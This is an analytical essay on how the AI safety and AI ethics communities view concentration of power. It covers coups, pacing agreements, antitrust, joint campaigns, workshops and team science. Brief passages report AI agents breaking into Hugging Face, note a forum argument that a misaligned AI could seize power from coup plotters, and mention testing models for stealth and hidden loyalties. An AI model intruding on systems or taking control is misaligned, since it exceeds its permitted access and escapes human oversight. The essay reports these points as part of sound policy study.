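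People on safety forums have moved towards AI Now's position by reasoning from their own premises. *The Alignment Trap* points out that making AI controllable also makes it useful to whoever controls it, so safety techniques could help a government or company dominate others. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the harms of AI to companies' power to make decisions for everyone without oversight. It cites Emily Bender, Gebru and Abeba Birhane alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

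Safety researchers also have their own reason to study human power grabs. In the forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that people who tried to seize a country with AI would have to trust it and could not easily have other people monitor it. A misaligned system might then take power. If that is right, preventing human coups would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

### Open models, licences and public ownership

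Remedies are harder to agree on than the problem. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, described a debate stuck between two bad outcomes. One camp would restrict powerful models because criminals or hostile states could misuse them, which would leave a few companies in control of the models. The other would release models openly to end that control, although nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once anyone can download it. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both worries legitimate and the choice between them a false one.

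They propose new public-interest institutions with enough money and computing power for frontier research. These institutions would train independent experts, advise governments and study companies' models under secure conditions, an arrangement between secrecy and unrestricted release. They complain that companies currently decide which outsiders may test a model, what those outsiders may study and how much they may publish.

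The diagnosis is convincing, but the funding plan is less so. Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, philanthropists and industry to support the institutions permanently. They admit that frontier laboratories once had similar aims, until the cost of research pushed them into commercial structures. An institution that needed computing power from the same companies could become just as dependent on them.

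Their two camps also do not match AI safety and AI ethics. Supporters of open models include start-ups, investors and many engineers who have little interest in fairness research. Brennan and colleagues are wary even of smaller models, a popular alternative, because Microsoft, Google and Meta release them too while still building enormous ones. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, is more sympathetic to AI but shares some of this pessimism. It notes that computers became smaller and more widely spread after the 1960s, whereas AI is moving into ever larger data centres.

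Publishing the strongest model would prevent any small group from having exclusive use of it, but would also let people plotting a coup remove any training that made it refuse to help them. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour sharing access among several parties, such as other branches of government and independent auditors, over publishing the model. Asawa and Gonzalez would probably accept this.

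Licensing is a more promising area for agreement. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving too fast for existing policy. He wanted the federal government to be able to block models that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net. In 2024 AI Now had studied the US drug approval system as a model for AI. But Amodei's tests concern dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, while AI Now would also restrict software that sets wages or spies on workers.

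People within each community disagree about public ownership of AI. The Wire's *Who Gets the Good AI Model* reports that more than 80 countries have endorsed a declaration, adopted in New Delhi in February 2026, that rejects leaving AI in the hands of a few states or corporations. India rents out over 38,000 graphics processors through a public portal for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each, which gives researchers an alternative to private clouds. But Brennan and colleagues warn that companies use talk of "public-interest AI" to attract taxpayers' money. State ownership of the only frontier laboratory would also make it easier for the state's leader to stage a coup. Both worries are weaker when several public bodies own the computing power and outsiders can see how they use it.

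### Agreements to slow down

The hardest remedy to judge is an agreement between AI companies to limit their own progress. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but would lose business if it did so alone. Anthropic therefore made its offer conditional. According to Lawfare, it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same in a way it could verify.

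The companies' leaders took up the idea in September. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). A week later, Amodei published a plan for slowing down and asked the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules. In November, Pachocki proposed a shared measure, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed that companies agree on capability limits and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

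Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and one that gave it one in five would score 5, which is better. A limit would forbid scores below some number until the safeguards were ready. Regulators could use the score as some indication of a model's ability, but not of its owner's power. Two companies' models could have equal scores even if one company ran a thousand times as many copies and supplied the army.

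Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal did not specify an initial limit, an inspector or a penalty. These details matter because they could determine whether an agreement spreads power or entrenches it.

Suppose two leading companies score 100 on an index of capability, a challenger scores 70, and all three gain 5 points a month. Without an agreement, the challenger stays 30 points behind. If an agreement bars everyone from passing 110, the leaders stop after two months and the challenger catches up after eight. If passing 110 instead requires a $300 million safety review, a leader with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.6% of it, while a challenger with $600 million pays half. The leaders then pass 110, but the challenger may never be able to.

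| Design choice | More likely to spread power | More likely to entrench the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to slow down | Only companies at the frontier | Smaller and open developers too |
| Who sets the limit | A public body that hears from rivals, workers and researchers | The leading companies in private |
| What the limit covers | Training and use inside the company | Public releases only |
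| Cost of approval | Rises with a company's size | The same for everyone |
| What companies may discuss | Tests, incidents and safeguards | Prices, customers and sales plans |

The third choice matters most for the danger of coups. If a limit covered only public releases, a company could keep much stronger models for its own staff, which is the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Even a well-designed limit could be profitable for the leading companies, because they would spend less on training while still selling their current products.

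Critics focused on that possibility. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, who calls the plan "a cartel by another name". The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Some lawyers thought that a coordinated pause could count as restricting output, which American antitrust law forbids. In July, two senators had already proposed an exemption for safety work. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need one, since airlines can share safety information under existing law. However, sharing information is easier to defend than agreeing to stop, so the airline example does not settle whether a joint pause would be legal.

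Karpf, who studies politics and technology, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but did not trust the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an outside evaluator, to bank supervision. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish banks. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah likewise wanted regulation but not on terms set by Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of AI Now's allies and some safety researchers could therefore support the same agreement if a public authority wrote and enforced it.

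### The charge of regulatory capture

In October the debate turned to companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also suggested how companies could hold safety talks without one. Eight days later, Alexander rejected the broader claim that companies use warnings about AI to get their competitors banned.

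Besides the survey of academics, Alexander relied on the history of the people involved. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had brought to OpenAI, suggested a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Others have left the companies to give warnings, including Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

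This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but not that the resulting rules would be fair to competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely opposed drinking, and bootleggers liked it because they made money selling alcohol illegally.

It is more useful to ask whom each rule would burden. California's 2025 AI safety law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require only the top laboratories to admit independent auditors, so neither looks like an attempt to crush small competitors. Restrictions on open models are more suspicious because they would fall mainly on rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to an approval process that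 drug companies design to be so expensive that it keeps cheap generics off the market. That comparison is fair if the tests are needlessly expensive, but a model can be dangerous even if it is free.

### Laws and campaigns with support from both sides

Several American campaigns have brought parts of the two communities together.

| Campaign | Support from AI safety | Support from AI ethics or economic justice | Outcome |
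|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), on safety duties for large models | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | Economic Security California Action | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025), on transparency and incident reports | Encode, Secure AI Project | Economic Security California Action | Became law |
| Stopping a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Encode, Future of Life Institute | AI Now, Public Citizen | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
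| Keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control (2024–25) | Former OpenAI staff, Geoffrey Hinton | Public Citizen | The nonprofit kept formal control but holds about a quarter of the shares |

The two Californian bills are the best examples of a combined remedy. Each paired safety duties with plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to the large companies. Two people from the Economic Security Project, whose Californian arm sponsored both bills, later contributed to AI Now's report. So some people work in both networks, even though the two accounts of power do not draw on each other.

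Not everyone concerned about corporate power supported SB 1047. Mozilla, which promotes open software and later joined the Humanity AI coalition, raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it because she thought it would hurt universities and open development. Both worried that a law meant to restrain large companies might weaken the alternatives to them. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's most contested duties, including the requirement to be able to shut a model down.

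Groups have found it easier to oppose things together than to make joint proposals. To oppose the ban on state laws, they only had to agree that states should be free to legislate, not on which laws states should pass. The OpenAI campaign needed even less coordination. Public Citizen and the former employees wrote to state officials separately. Public Citizen mainly wanted to protect charitable assets, while the former employees feared that investors would control a dangerous technology.

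### How far the agreement goes

The AI safety and AI ethics communities both study how AI could let a few people escape everyone else's control, and people in both now name AI companies as a likely cause.

Their terms have converged less. For AI Now, a company has too much power if it can set the conditions under which others work, build software or receive public services. Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on illegitimate control of a state. A company could dominate cloud computing for decades without planning a coup, and a general could stage a coup using AI from a minor supplier. Researchers who count both as "concentration of power" should report them separately, because breaking up the cloud company would not prevent the general's coup.

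The communities agree on some remedies, including independent audits, protection for state laws and having more than one supplier, and partly agree on licensing and public computing. People still disagree about open models and pacing agreements, often within the same community. The campaigns show that organisations can cooperate on a bill, but they provide little evidence about individual researchers, most of whom never took a public position.

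AI ethics and AI safety researchers still use almost entirely separate methods. AI Now collects cases and works with the people affected, while Davidson and colleagues reason from scenarios about future systems. A joint project could start with one government department that is replacing staff with AI. Experts in public contracts could find out who may change the model's instructions, who can inspect it and whether the department could switch supplier. Safety researchers could test whether the model refuses unlawful orders and search it for hidden loyalties, and former officials could describe which orders their colleagues used to block. Secrecy would probably rule out the armed forces, where the danger of a coup is greatest, so a tax office or welfare agency would be a more realistic starting point.

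## Workshops, associations and research centres

The people needed for a joint study of AI in a tax office seldom attend the same events. Organisers have tried for years to bring together at least the AI safety and AI ethics researchers. In December 2019, a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a panel with Roel Dobbe, Jacob Metcalf and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio on why people working on fairness, ethics and safety misunderstood one another. AI safety and AI ethics were still far apart in 2025.

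### Stanford, November 2023

In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) recorded the speakers and disagreements at a two-day workshop run by two Stanford centres and the MINT Lab, Seth Lazar's group at the Australian National University. Speakers from universities, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and the nonprofit AI2 gave the 12 talks. Shazeda Ahmed opened with the study of AI safety as an epistemic culture, and suggested in the discussion that ethics researchers could learn from how safety researchers build a community.

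The sharpest disputes were about who may speak for the public. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had asked focus groups from four marginalised communities in the United States what rules a language model should follow. The participants' rules differed from those that developers had written. The audience asked whether a leading AI developer could make such a process legitimate, why researchers rather than participants had drafted the final rules, and whether advocacy groups should have taken part. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. The resulting model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was slightly less biased on a standard test. The audience worried that the process favoured majority views, because Ganguli's team had kept only principles with broad support.

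Participants also disagreed about formal methods. Tegan Maharaj recommended simulating whole populations to find risks, as researchers had done to compare ways of tracing COVID-19 contacts. Some replied that researchers often quantify rich concepts too early. Shalaleh Rismani had adapted a method from safety engineering that starts by listing the losses to avoid, so it works less well for a chatbot, whose possible uses nobody can list.

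Participants did exchange ideas, but none of the workshop's 12 talks was mainly about losing control of AI. The workshop is evidence that ethics researchers can talk with AI companies' staff, but weaker evidence that they can talk with people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

### A safety theorem used to argue for inclusion

Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a result from technical AI safety to argue for wider participation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* features of the world but can tell an AI system about only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

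1. The person wants more of every feature.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.
3. The system maximises a score that depends only on the *J* listed features.
4. If an unlisted feature is above its minimum, the system can take a little from it, spend that on a listed feature and score higher. The system therefore settles only when every unlisted feature has reached its minimum.
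5. If gains from the listed features shrink as they grow, and the unlisted ones can fall far enough, the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

The last step assumes that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If an unlisted feature can fall without limit, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off.

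Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system's score counts only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
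| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system looks successful at first because the total rises, but it then keeps going and leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell replaced the one person with four, who each care about a different feature. The mathematics stays the same. If the system counts only the first two people, the other two go from 7 to 0, so they miss the benefits and also lose what they already had.

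Audience members objected that this assumes the features are independent. In the model, the system can always lower one feature without lowering another, and doing so always frees resources. Real interests are often connected. If advertisers pay less when users are miserable, harming users' well-being also reduces revenue, which gives the system a reason to protect them even if its objective leaves out their well-being. Exclusion is therefore most dangerous for people whose welfare has little effect on anything the system optimizes, such as those with no money to spend. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also used a stricter kind of independence, in which each feature adds a separate amount to utility and to cost, but only as one way of guaranteeing the last step.

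Moving from one person to several also raises a question of fairness. A single designer would be happy to stop partway, at a total of 20. If the features belong to four different people, two of them have each given up 2 by then, and the theorem cannot be used to decide whether they should accept that.

A bigger gap is that the theorem covers what a system counts but not who attends meetings. A company could measure a group's interests without inviting anyone from it, or invite people and ignore them. The theorem supports wider participation only if developers tend to overlook people who are absent. That is plausible, and social scientists could test it.

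Adding one more group to the list does not solve the problem either, because those still unlisted lose just as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the unlisted features constant or letting people revise the score at regular intervals. One of their rules is to keep promoting whichever features matter most at the margin, which would stop the system in the example at 5, 5, 5 and 5. The rule works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. This makes a lasting right to object more valuable to excluded groups than a single consultation.

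### Three workshops on life after AGI

Another series of workshops came out of AI safety. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, the first two names on *Gradual Disempowerment*, organised it with the computer scientist David Duvenaud and others. The workshops are about what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025) said the first workshop, in July 2025, would draw on political theory, economics, history and other fields, but the final programme included no university economist or historian.

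The next two workshops took place in San Diego in December 2025 and in Berkeley in May 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) list their provisional speakers.

| Workshop | Speakers | From academic social science | From AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13 | 1, or 2 counting law | 0 |
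| December 2025 (draft programme) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2026 (first list) | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The social scientists are the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, the economist Anton Korinek and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve. The two speakers counted under AI ethics, Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, are philosophers who also work on AI safety. A few speakers could be classified differently, but social scientists would still be a small minority. They also had little speaking time in July. The recordings listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* total about 127 minutes, of which MacInnes had 13 and the two keynote speakers, both from the AI safety community, had 52.

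The December workshop was based on the assumptions that AI will be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. This let participants discuss economics without first arguing about alignment. But many ethics researchers reject the first assumption and many safety researchers reject the second, so they might reasonably have chosen not to attend.

### Does competition erode welfare?

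The best exchange of the series was about whether competition between states makes them treat their citizens worse. MacInnes presented work done with Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019. According to the notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions much as natural selection does among animals. A technology that seems harmless can then reduce well-being if it gives an advantage to states that limit their citizens' welfare.

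Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI spoke next and argued that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain welfare.

Both can be right, because MacInnes claimed only that competition sometimes has this effect. The number of states could matter a lot. Suppose each state has a 5% chance per decade of cutting welfare to get ahead, and that one such state forces all the others to follow. Welfare then has a 90% chance of surviving the decade if there are two states, but only a 36% chance if there are 20. If the United States and China are the only serious competitors in AI, Patell's special case may apply.

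A historian could test Kulveit and colleagues' claim that states look after the people they need by checking whether welfare fell when armies began to need fewer soldiers. The two talks lasted 19 minutes in total, which was too short to investigate the disagreement they revealed.

In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud (2025) wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. The best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Duvenaud regretted not pressing speakers for more precise predictions, and worried that the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control. This is one person's judgment of 13 mostly short talks, but organisers rarely criticise their own events. After the December meeting, some participants thought they were beginning to agree on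 useful ways to approach the question. One complained that the meeting had included little specific discussion of economics or politics, mostly because it was nobody's job to think about them.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The association, known as IASEAI, is the most ambitious attempt to create a permanent organisation for both fields. A steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work on it in May 2024. Its affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the humanitarian group CDAC Network, which reports that IASEAI has more than 2,000 members.

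CDAC Network says thousands of people attended the first conference, in Paris in February 2025. That is hard to reconcile with attendance at the second, which drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The larger number may include people who watched online.

The first conference had over 40 talks, with specialised tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment, which are mostly safety topics. Some sessions mixed disciplines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes a panel on which Kasirzadeh questioned a machine learning researcher, a philosopher of existential risk, a legal scholar and the head of a policy organisation about who decides when AI is "safe enough". SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that the economist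 Joseph Stiglitz disputed that markets alone would make AI serve society. But *IASEAI '25* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, which itself campaigned for AI safety, concluded that the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to the cause.

The clearest case of joint work at the 2026 conference was a workshop on human oversight, described in DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*. The AI researchers Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski organised it with a psychologist, Markus Langer, and a legal scholar, Johann Laux. They asked what makes oversight effective and how it differs from other ways of involving people, with the EU AI Act in mind. The answer is useful both to ethics researchers, who want someone to be answerable for a decision, and to safety researchers, who want someone able to stop a system.

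The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 papers, including a test of whether advanced models can act stealthily and a study of fairness in recommendation systems. Another paper argues that safety evaluations should consider cascading effects, which is a structural question. But of 25 titles from the volume, only Roytburg and Miller's names both AI safety and AI ethics, and their paper studies how far apart the two fields are. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's standard, publishing in the same volume does not count as engagement between the fields.

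At least some of the association's money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, recommended $1.85 million in general support (2025) and later another $1.95 million (2026), in notices titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Margaret Mitchell, who publicly rejected the pause letter, now sits on one of the association's committees. Her role suggests that the old quarrel need not prevent cooperation, but the association would look more balanced if a technology-justice funder matched those grants.

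### Research centres, and what the meetings led to

Events last a few days, so lasting joint work depends on people with paid posts. Four university groups have supported some of it.

| Centre | Size and money | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| MINT Lab, Australian National University | A group built around one philosopher, Lazar | The Stanford workshop and a 2025 retreat |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute, University of Toronto | An institute founded with part of a C$100 million gift to the university | Support for the July 2025 workshop |
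| Cambridge's centres for existential risk and for the future of intelligence | Two centres, the second started with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2019 paper on near- and long-term concerns |
| Institute for Complex Social Dynamics, Carnegie Mellon University | A university institute | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of papers |

In each case one or two people made most of the links between fields, and a large budget did not necessarily produce more joint papers. The same few people also appear at several of the meetings. Gabriel, who spoke at Stanford, and Kasirzadeh, who had moderated the Paris panel, were both on the programme in San Diego. A centre that lost one such person could lose its link to the other field. Funders comparing centres should therefore ask how many salaried staff have published in both fields, how many of the centre's last 20 papers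 had authors from both, and how long those posts are funded.

Some outcomes of these meetings can be traced. Jacqueline Harding, who helped to write up the Stanford workshop, later co-wrote *What Is AI Safety?*, which defines the field broadly. Lazar followed the workshop with the 2025 retreat. The first post-AGI workshop led to two more, and Roytburg and Miller published at the association's conference. No grant or academic post clearly resulted from any of these meetings. At least four of the Stanford talks presented papers that were already public, so those papers did not result from the workshop.

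Even the outcomes that followed a meeting might have happened without it. An organiser with more qualified applicants than places could test this by choosing among them at random, then checking a year later who had co-authored work with someone from the other field. Several organisers would have to pool their results, because one event would be too small. If 6 of 100 participants had co-authored such work, compared with 3 of 100 rejected applicants, the difference could easily be due to chance.

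### Choices for an organiser

The dispute between MacInnes and Patell would make a good subject for a longer meeting, and it shows what an organiser has to decide.

Limiting a workshop to invited guests keeps the discussion expert, but organisers tend to invite people they know. They could let a historian of the welfare state and an ethics researcher who studies automated benefits each choose a quarter of the guests. The game theorists at the workshop would then face people who know how governments have actually cut welfare.

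A workshop theme as broad as "Life after AGI" lets everyone give their usual talk. A narrower question would be whether a government would cut support for citizens whose work it no longer needed if a rival did so first. Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition* (2026) announced a London conference on a similarly narrow question. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a labour centre at Harvard Law School invited 100 people, including policymakers and staff of AI companies, to discuss what say workers have inside those companies. Labour scholars care about this as a matter of rights, and safety researchers care because employees may be the first to notice a danger.

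Each side of the disagreement could write down beforehand what evidence would change its mind, then restate the other's argument until the other side accepts the summary. MacInnes might name a period in which rival states became more generous even though they needed fewer soldiers. Patell might say whether the equilibrium holds when a third state is added. A chair should stop the group from settling on a compromise that neither side believes.

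With $60,000, an organiser could bring 30 people together at $800 each and use the remaining $36,000 for three follow-up grants of $12,000, each awarded to a pair of participants. The members of each pair should come from different fields and have met at the event. Announcing the grants in advance gives people a reason to talk to strangers.

An organiser can often tell during the day that people are talking past each other:

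- Speakers do not respond to one another. In July 2025, Duvenaud described only one talk out of 13 as a reply to another.
- Listeners cannot tell what would prove a claim wrong. Schaeffer was unsure whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong", which probably means that the talk needed a concrete prediction.
- The notes use one word, such as "alignment" or "harm", for different things, and nobody has asked which is meant.
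- Guests spend the breaks with the colleagues they came with.
- The closing statement is one that everybody could have signed before they arrived.

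## Building and running a mixed team

Two people who meet at a workshop and win a small follow-up grant usually then have to do research together for a year or more. Team science, the empirical study of how research teams work and what makes them succeed, gives some idea of what to expect and which habits help. Most of its evidence is correlational, and little of it comes from fields whose members disagree about whether the problem being studied exists.

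### Fewer papers, fewer grants, more citations

*Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) summarises a study of 854 scientists at American research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. Leahey, a sociologist, and two colleagues scored each article from 0 to 1, with higher scores for articles whose references came from many fields that were far apart. Scientists whose average score was 0.1 higher published about 7% fewer articles over their careers but received about 7% more citations for each, so their total citations were roughly the same. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more articles that were cited very often and more that were cited very little.

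Slower workers might prefer interdisciplinary research, so the team also compared each scientist's output from year to year. The same people published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary. This rules out fixed differences between people as the explanation, but they may have published less because problems that need several fields are harder.

The delay seems to come before peer review. In two journals, interdisciplinary articles spent no longer under review than others, and Leahey concludes that the main hurdle is planning, coordinating and doing the research. Citing many neighbouring fields did not lower output, but combining unrelated ones did, though less for people who had written together before. Machine learning and sociology are far apart, so a team that joins them can expect to publish less. Scientists who wrote separate papers for different fields, without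 combining the fields in one paper, published more than others, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Grants are also harder to win for interdisciplinary research. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to Australia's main scheme for basic research. It too scored interdisciplinarity from 0 to 1, counting both the spread of fields and the distance between them. Its fitted line gives a success rate of 20.5% for single-field proposals and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary, or about five and seven applications per grant respectively.

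The gap remained after controlling for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. It appeared in nearly every field, so it did not arise merely because applicants from successful fields had teamed up with applicants from less successful ones. But the data cannot show whether reviewers were biased or the proposals were less focused, so it is unclear whether better reviewers or better proposals would help.

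Working across universities may cause more trouble than working across disciplines. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects produced more knowledge, tools and trained students when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Projects with more universities did less of this and achieved less. In an earlier study of 62 projects, the same researchers found that those with many disciplines did about as well as those with few. These results don't prove that coordination causes success, because well-coordinated projects may also have had better leaders or easier problems, but coordination takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

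### Whether small teams are more original

In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They concluded that small teams tend to introduce new ideas and large teams to develop existing ones. They called a paper disruptive if later researchers cited it without citing the work it built on. The index is

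*D* = (*N<sub>F</sub>* − *N<sub>B</sub>*) / (*N<sub>F</sub>* + *N<sub>B</sub>* + *N<sub>R</sub>*),

where *N<sub>F</sub>* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *N<sub>B</sub>* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *N<sub>R</sub>* the number that cite only its references.

An earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the team-size effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author and allowed for the papers' content. Computer science was an exception, perhaps because the data covered journals, while computer scientists publish mostly at conferences.

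However, listing more references can lower a paper's score on the index even if its ideas stay the same, and this lowers the scores of large teams because they cite more references. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the original paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only its references. *D* is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. If the paper had listed ten more references, 20 of the 60 might also cite one of those, and another 200 papers might cite only the added references. *D* would then be (40 − 40)/400, or 0.

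Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, removed references at random until papers by teams of every size had similar numbers of them. This reversed the result, and larger teams scored as more disruptive. Huang and Xie also devised an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time, and its average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. But the index also tends to rise with citations, and large teams' papers get more of them, so it may partly measure popularity.

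Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had defended the original result against earlier critics. They found that small teams still scored higher on the index after adjusting for the number of references, if citations were counted over ten years or more. But Huang and Xie's reversal held for periods of up to 30 years. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that teams of 25 differed from teams of two by only 0.09 standard deviations. With even the direction in dispute, this evidence is no basis for choosing between four members and eight. The number of working relationships is a more useful guide, since four people form six pairs and eight people form 28.

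### How far the findings carry over

The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) drew heavily on studies of military, business and sports teams, and assumed that their lessons would apply to scientists. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) still found little research on science teams specifically, and warned that findings from other teams might not apply to them.

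The results on coordination probably apply best to research on structural risk. Even a small mixed team lacks a common vocabulary, has to combine different kinds of knowledge and cannot finish one member's work without another's. Slow planning may do more damage than it did to the scientists Leahey studied, because a company can replace an AI model before the team has agreed how to study it. The results on citations matter less, since a government may buy its next AI system long before anyone can count a paper's citations. None of these studies focused on teams in which one member suspects another's field of serving the AI industry.

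### A city that takes advice from AI

Suppose a city uses an AI model to advise officials on which streets to repair, which community groups to fund and which rented homes to inspect. Officials still sign every decision. A machine learning researcher, an economist, a sociologist and a political theorist want to know whether the advice changes who decides. Power could move from officials to their managers, from councillors to officials, or from all of them to whoever writes the model's instructions.

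| Member | Task | Data | Publication to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | Find out what changes the model's advice | Saved advice, instructions and settings, plus altered test cases | A dated preprint, then a conference paper |
| Economist | Estimate how often the advice changes a decision | An experiment on 2,000 decisions | The joint article |
| Sociologist | Find out whose opinion prevails and when people stop checking | Four months in the offices and 40 interviews | A sociology article |
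| Political theorist | Define "deciding" and judge which changes matter | The city's rules on who may decide, and 20 borderline cases | A theory article |

Only one of the four publications combines all the methods. This limits the loss of output that Leahey found and gives each member work that their own discipline will recognise.

Officials who follow the model's advice in 95% of cases might have made the same choices without it, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the model influences them. The economist therefore asks the city to hide the advice in 200 randomly chosen cases until the official has written down a provisional decision. If 83% of those decisions match the hidden advice, the advice raises agreement by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The estimate could be slightly off because people may think harder when they have to write down a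 decision first.

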